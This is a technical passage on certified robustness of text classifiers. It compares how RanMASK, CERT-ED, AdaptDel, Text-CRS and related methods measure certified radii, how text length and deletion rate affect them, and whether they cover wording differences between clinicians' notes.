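Another option is to treat dependent words as one unit, with "low resistance" and "high susceptibility" as its two allowed forms. SAFER can replace such units in its random copies, provided the program divides every allowed text into units in the same way. This isn't enough for IBP, because a box records the range of each coordinate separately, so the smallest box around the two valid phrases also contains "high resistance" and "low susceptibility". A zonotope can represent the two phrases as the ends of a line segment, which excludes both wrong combinations at the input, though later layers may still loosen the bounds.

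## How large are the certified regions?

Certified regions are small when an attacker can substitute any word and much larger when replacements must come from a synonym table. For a typical news item of 38 words, RanMASK certifies a prediction against changes to any four or five words. A certificate based on a synonym table can cover changes to all 38 words, but only to the listed alternatives. Papers report the size of these regions in at least six different units.

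| Unit | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed | Substituted words, or also inserted and deleted ones | RanMASK, CERT-ED |
| Share of the text | Changed words divided by all words | RanMASK |
| Texts covered | Every text within the radius | CERT-ED, AdaptDel |
| Embedding distance | How far the word vectors may move | DeepT |
| Synonym rank | Sum of the replacements' places in their synonym lists | Text-CRS |
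| Character edits | Inserted, deleted or replaced characters | A 2025 certificate for convolutional networks |

The choice of unit can change which collection has the larger certified region. Huang, Marchant and colleagues ran RanMASK on several collections with 90% of the words masked. Spam emails had a larger region than news items when it was measured in words or texts, but a smaller one when it was measured as a share of the text.

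| | News items (AG News) | Spam emails |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 38 words | 228 words |
| Median radius | 4 words | 6 words |
| Share of an average text | 10.6% | 2.6% |
| Texts covered (median) | 8 × 10²² | 3 × 10³⁷ |

### Many texts, few real sentences

If an attacker may change up to d words of an n-word text to any word in a vocabulary of V words, the number of possible texts is

Σᵢ C(n, i) × (V − 1)ⁱ, for i = 0, …, d.

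Huang, Marchant and colleagues use V = 50,265, the size of RoBERTa's vocabulary. For a 38-word news item and d = 2, this gives about 1.8 × 10¹² texts. Almost all of them are nonsense, because most words do not fit in most places. If every word had eight synonyms, only 45,297 of the texts, or about one in 39 million, would consist entirely of original words and their synonyms.

A synonym-table certificate for the same item would cover 9³⁸, or about 1.8 × 10³⁶, texts. That is 10²⁴ times as many as RanMASK's certificate covers, but it excludes misspellings and unlisted words, which RanMASK includes. Neither region contains the other, so the larger count does not make the synonym-table certificate stronger.

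Counting the texts in a certified region also makes modest gains in radius look enormous. *AdaptDel* reports that the median number of texts its certificates cover is up to 30 orders of magnitude higher than for earlier certificates. In the CERT-ED results for spam, increasing the median radius from six edits to ten raised the count by 28 orders of magnitude, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only four or five extra edits. AdaptDel's average gain in mean radius, a little over 50%, is easier to interpret.

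### Distance in embedding space

DeepT, the zonotope method for transformers, measures how far a word's vector can move before the proof fails. This radius depends on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every word vector by ten and dividing the first layer's weights by ten leaves the network's scores unchanged but makes the radius ten times as large. Radii from models with different embeddings therefore cannot be compared without further information, such as the usual distance between synonyms in each model.

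La Malfa and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, estimate a text's maximal safe radius, which is the distance from its vector to the nearest point where the label changes. Computing this radius exactly is impractical, so they compute lower and upper bounds. For the lower bound, they bound the network's outputs with linear functions and find a distance within which the label provably stays the same. For the upper bound, they search for word substitutions that change the label, because the distance from the original text to any such altered text is at least the radius. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences of substitutions and spends more time on the promising ones, and they filter out replacements that do not fit the grammar.

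Only the lower limit is a certificate, and even the exact radius can be a poor guide to synonyms. The two-dimensional clinic example with the higher constant shows why. "Severe" has the vector (3, 1), and the nearest point where the label changes is (1.75, 1.25), so the maximal safe radius is

√(1.25² + 0.25²) = 1.27.

The nearest synonym, "serious" at (2, 2), is 1.41 away. The safe region around "severe" therefore contains no other word, although the network gives all three synonyms the same label. A large region, by contrast, may contain many words that aren't synonyms.

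### Published radii in words

RanMASK and CERT-ED both report median radii for RoBERTa. A median radius of five means that certified accuracy, the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate, is at least 50% for five changes and at most 50% for six.

| Method and year | Data | Length in words | Share hidden | Accuracy on unaltered text | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
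| RanMASK, 2023 | AG News | 38 | 90% | 91.1% | 5 words |
| RanMASK, repeated in 2024 | AG News | 38 | 90% | 92.4% | 4 words |
| RanMASK, 2023 | SST2 | about 19 | 80% | 81.4% | 2 words |
| CERT-ED, 2024 | AG News | 38 | 90% | 91.7% | 3 edits |
| CERT-ED, 2024 | IMDB | 231 | 95% | 85.6% | 3 edits |
| CERT-ED, 2024 | Spam emails | 228 | 95% | 97.8% | 10 edits |
| CERT-ED, 2024 | LUN | 270 | 95% | 96.1% | 10 edits |
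| CERT-ED, 2024 | SatNews | 385 | 95% | 92.1% | 8 edits |

The two RanMASK results for AG News differ by one word. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 test items and the repeat used all 7,600, which may explain part of the difference. The five-word figure also depends on setting β equal to the vote share, which can produce false certificates.

As a share of the text, the median certified radius was similar on the two datasets, at 10.0% on SST2 and 11.4% on AG News. Counted in words, the radius was two on SST2 and five on AG News. Zeng and colleagues introduced the percentage measure because texts differ in length.

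Text-CRS is not in the table because its radius for synonyms is a sum of ranks. It also reports certified accuracies without a minimum radius. The radii in the earlier example, 23 and 115, are both 46% of the length of their synonym lists, so a radius in ranks is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives that length.

Zhang and colleagues compare methods by whether the certified radius is "practical", meaning that it corresponds to a number of changed words. They call the radius practical for SAFER and Text-CRS but not for RanMASK, even though RanMASK's radius is already a number of words. They treat DeepT as having no certified radius, although it certifies distances in embedding space.

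### Can Text-CRS radii be converted into edits?

Huang, Marchant and colleagues object that Text-CRS certifies zero insertions or deletions. Their objection depends on how Text-CRS represents a deletion, which is by blanking out the word and moving the blank to the end. Deleting the first of n words moves each of the other n − 1 words one place and the blank n − 1 places, for a total of 2(n − 1) places. The certificate allows at most n places, even with a unanimous vote. For n = 256, this deletion requires 510 places, but the certificate allows at most 256.

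This calculation assumes that the text fills the input window. Text-CRS pads shorter texts with blanks, and the deleted word's blank only has to move past the remaining words. In a 20-word message with a window of 256 places, deleting the first word requires a total movement of 2 × 19 = 38 places, well within the limit. The objection holds for texts that fill more than about half of the window, but seems too strong for shorter ones. It also applies to deletions at the worst position, and removing a word near the end moves few others.

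### Character edits

Another certificate from 2025 limits how much a single character edit can change a convolutional network's output. The number of such edits between two texts is their Levenshtein distance. Let F(x) be the difference between the scores of the top label and the runner-up, and suppose one edit can change F by at most G. After r edits, F is still at least F(x) − rG, so the label is safe as long as

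r × G < F(x).

If F(x) = 2.5 and G = 1, the certificate covers two edits. Training keeps G at a fixed small value, so one run of the network is enough to compute the radius.

A convolutional network suits this method because it applies the same calculation to every short window of text. Inserting a character shifts all the later ones, but most windows still contain the same characters as before. With windows of five characters, an insertion removes at most four old windows and creates at most five new ones. If the network adds up the results from all windows, the sum can change only by a limited amount, however long the text is. Each further layer needs its own limit, and these limits are multiplied together.

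On AG News, 38.80% of items had a correct and certified label for one edit and 13.93% for two, so the median radius is zero. *AdaptDel* describes both the accuracy and the guarantees as significantly weaker than those from smoothing, but certification needs no random copies and was about 10,000 times as fast as existing approaches.

A radius in characters is also much smaller than the same number in words. Changing "dyspnoea" to "dyspnea" takes one character edit, but "severe" to "serious" takes five and "fracture" to "fx" takes seven. RanMASK counts each as a one-word change. A radius of two characters could protect a clinic's classifier against some spelling variants and typing errors, but very few synonyms.

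### How length shrinks the certified share

RanMASK's radius depends mainly on the share of words that remain visible, so it hardly grows with the length of the text. In the best case, with a unanimous vote and β = 1, RanMASK certifies a text of h words with k visible against d changes if more than half of the possible copies hide all the changed words:

C(h − d, k) / C(h, k) > ½.

The left-hand side is a product of d fractions, each of which is the chance that one more changed word is hidden. For 100 words with ten visible, six changes give

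90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96 × 85/95 = 0.522.

A seventh change multiplies this by 84/94 and gives 0.467, so the largest possible radius is six words. For 500 words with 50 visible, the product of the six fractions from 450/500 to 445/495 is 0.530, and a seventh change lowers it to 0.476. The radius is again six because every fraction is close to 0.9 however long the text is.

| Text | Words | Largest radius | Share of the text |
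|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical side-effect report | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Note in the specialty study, short | 180 | 6 | 3.3% |
| Note in the specialty study, long | 230 | 6 | 2.6% |
| Longer clinical note | 500 | 6 | 1.2% |
| Long discharge summary | 2,000 | 6 | 0.3% |

The two lengths for the specialty study, 180 and 230 words, are the ends of its most common range. A longer document usually contains more terms that another writer might phrase differently, so a fixed radius covers less of the likely variation.

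CERT-ED has the same limit of six at a 90% deletion rate, and its measured radii grow only slightly with length. In the shortest quarter of film reviews, which averaged 92 words, the median number of texts in a certified region corresponds to a radius of two edits. In the longest quarter, which averaged 461 words, it corresponds to three. The radius therefore fell from about 2.2% of the average length to 0.7%. No quarter in any of the five collections had a longer average, so applying these results to discharge summaries of several thousand words would be an extrapolation.

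Long documents also cause a practical problem for masking. RoBERTa reads at most 512 word fragments at once, and each mask counts towards that limit. A 2,000-word summary would not fit even with 90% of its words masked, but deleting those words instead would leave about 200, which would usually fit.

### Keeping a fixed number of words

The certified share need not fall as texts get longer if the number of visible words stays the same. In a 500-word text with only ten words visible, RanMASK's best-case radius rises from 6 to 33 words, or 6.6% of the text. The share is almost the same, 6%, in a 100-word text with ten visible words.

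*AdaptDel* applies this idea to deletion. For a text of n words, it sets the deletion rate to the larger of

t₀ and 1 − k/n,

where t₀ is the minimum rate and k is about (1 − t₀) times the average length of the texts. For film reviews with an average of 231 words and t₀ = 0.9, k is 23. Reviews of average length or shorter keep the 90% rate, while a 1,000-word text gets a rate of 97.7%. In the best case, the certificate then covers 29 substitutions instead of six.

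Insertions and deletions are harder to certify with this method because they change the text's length, and with it the deletion rate. The program therefore bounds the votes for every possible combination of insertion, deletion and substitution counts at a given radius. This is practical because the rate depends only on length. If it depended on the words themselves, the program might have to examine every neighbouring text separately.

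On Yelp, the gains were greatest for the longest quarter of reviews, and results for the shorter half were slightly mixed. Accuracy on unaltered text stayed within about two points of the older smoothing methods. A variant called AdaptDel+ gave the highest certified accuracy for large regions. It groups texts by length and uses training data to choose how many words to keep for each group.

But the classifier still receives only about 23 words from each 1,000-word document. A word that occurs only once appears in about one in 43 copies, compared with one in ten at a fixed 90% rate.

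### What a larger radius costs

Hiding more words is the most direct way to enlarge the region. Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested CERT-ED at seven deletion rates. Each cell below shows accuracy on unaltered text and the median radius, measured in edits.

| Deletion rate | AG News | IMDB | Spam emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.8%, 0 | 94.3%, 0 | 98.2%, 0 |
| 60% | 95.1%, 1 | 93.2%, 1 | 98.5%, 1 |
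| 70% | 94.6%, 1 | 93.0%, 1 | 98.2%, 1 |
| 80% | 93.3%, 2 | 89.6%, 1 | 97.8%, 3 |
| 90% | 91.7%, 3 | 88.3%, 2 | 97.8%, 6 |
| 95% | 87.8%, 3 | 85.6%, 3 | 97.8%, 10 |
| 99% | 25.1%, 0 | 68.0%, 6 | 84.2%, 25 |

The accuracy lost by raising the rate depends on the task. For spam, raising the rate from 80% to 95% more than tripled the median radius without any loss of accuracy. For film reviews, the same increase added two edits to the radius and lowered accuracy by four points. For news items, raising the rate from 90% to 95% lowered accuracy by four points without increasing the radius. At 99%, about two thirds of the copies of a 38-word news item contain no words, so the classifier does no better than guessing among four topics.

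A clinic would have to plot such a curve for its own labels. The curve for a filter of medical messages would probably resemble the one for spam, while the curve for urgency labels might be steeper, like the one for sentiment.

Restricting the allowed edits can enlarge the certified region without reducing accuracy. Huang, Marchant and colleagues derive separate radii for different types of edit. Suppose 99% of the copies of a message vote "urgent" and 1% vote "routine", with a deletion rate of 90%. The certificate covers up to six edits of any type, or up to 37 edits if they only remove words. Each copy of the shortened message is also a possible copy of the full one, so the small "routine" share for the full message limits the share for the shortened one. After r words are removed, the "routine" share is at most 0.01/0.9ʳ, which stays below one half up to r = 37. The larger region would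 suit a clinic that receives abridged notes, but it does not cover synonym substitution.

Robust training also enlarges certified regions. Training on masked or shortened copies makes the votes more nearly unanimous, which brings the radius closer to the limit set by the masking or deletion rate but cannot raise that limit. Worst-case training with interval bounds yields more certificates but lowers accuracy on unaltered text.

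Smaller synonym sets can also raise certified accuracy, but they make each certified region smaller, not larger, and the cost is lower coverage.

### How much do two clinicians' notes differ?

A certified radius is useful if it is larger than the differences in wording that occur in practice. For clinical text, the natural comparison is with the number of words that differ between two clinicians' accounts of the same case. The papers on RanMASK, CERT-ED and AdaptDel do not measure this, since their data are news, reviews and emails.

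Even short notes can differ by more word edits than the usual radii cover. Suppose one doctor writes "Elderly man with severe shortness of breath since yesterday. Previous heart attack. No chest pain." Another writes "Elderly male with marked dyspnoea for one day. Previous myocardial infarction. Denies chest pain." Ignoring punctuation, the notes have 15 and 14 words and share five in the same order. Turning the first into the second takes nine substitutions and one deletion. At a 90% deletion rate, CERT-ED can certify at most six edits, too few to cover these ten. At 95% the limit is 13, but each copy of the first note would contain less than one word on average.

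A table of phrases could cover the whole change, but it would have to pair "shortness of breath" with "dyspnoea", "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction", and even "since yesterday" with "for one day".

Researchers could measure how much clinical notes vary by asking several clinicians to write notes from the same recorded consultation. For each pair of notes with the same correct label, they would compute the edit distance before and after replacing terms in the synonym table with concept identifiers. If the median distance fell from 40 edits to 15, for example, the table would account for most of the variation, but a certified radius of six would still be too small for a typical pair. The share of pairs within the certified radius would be more informative for a hospital than the number of texts in the region.
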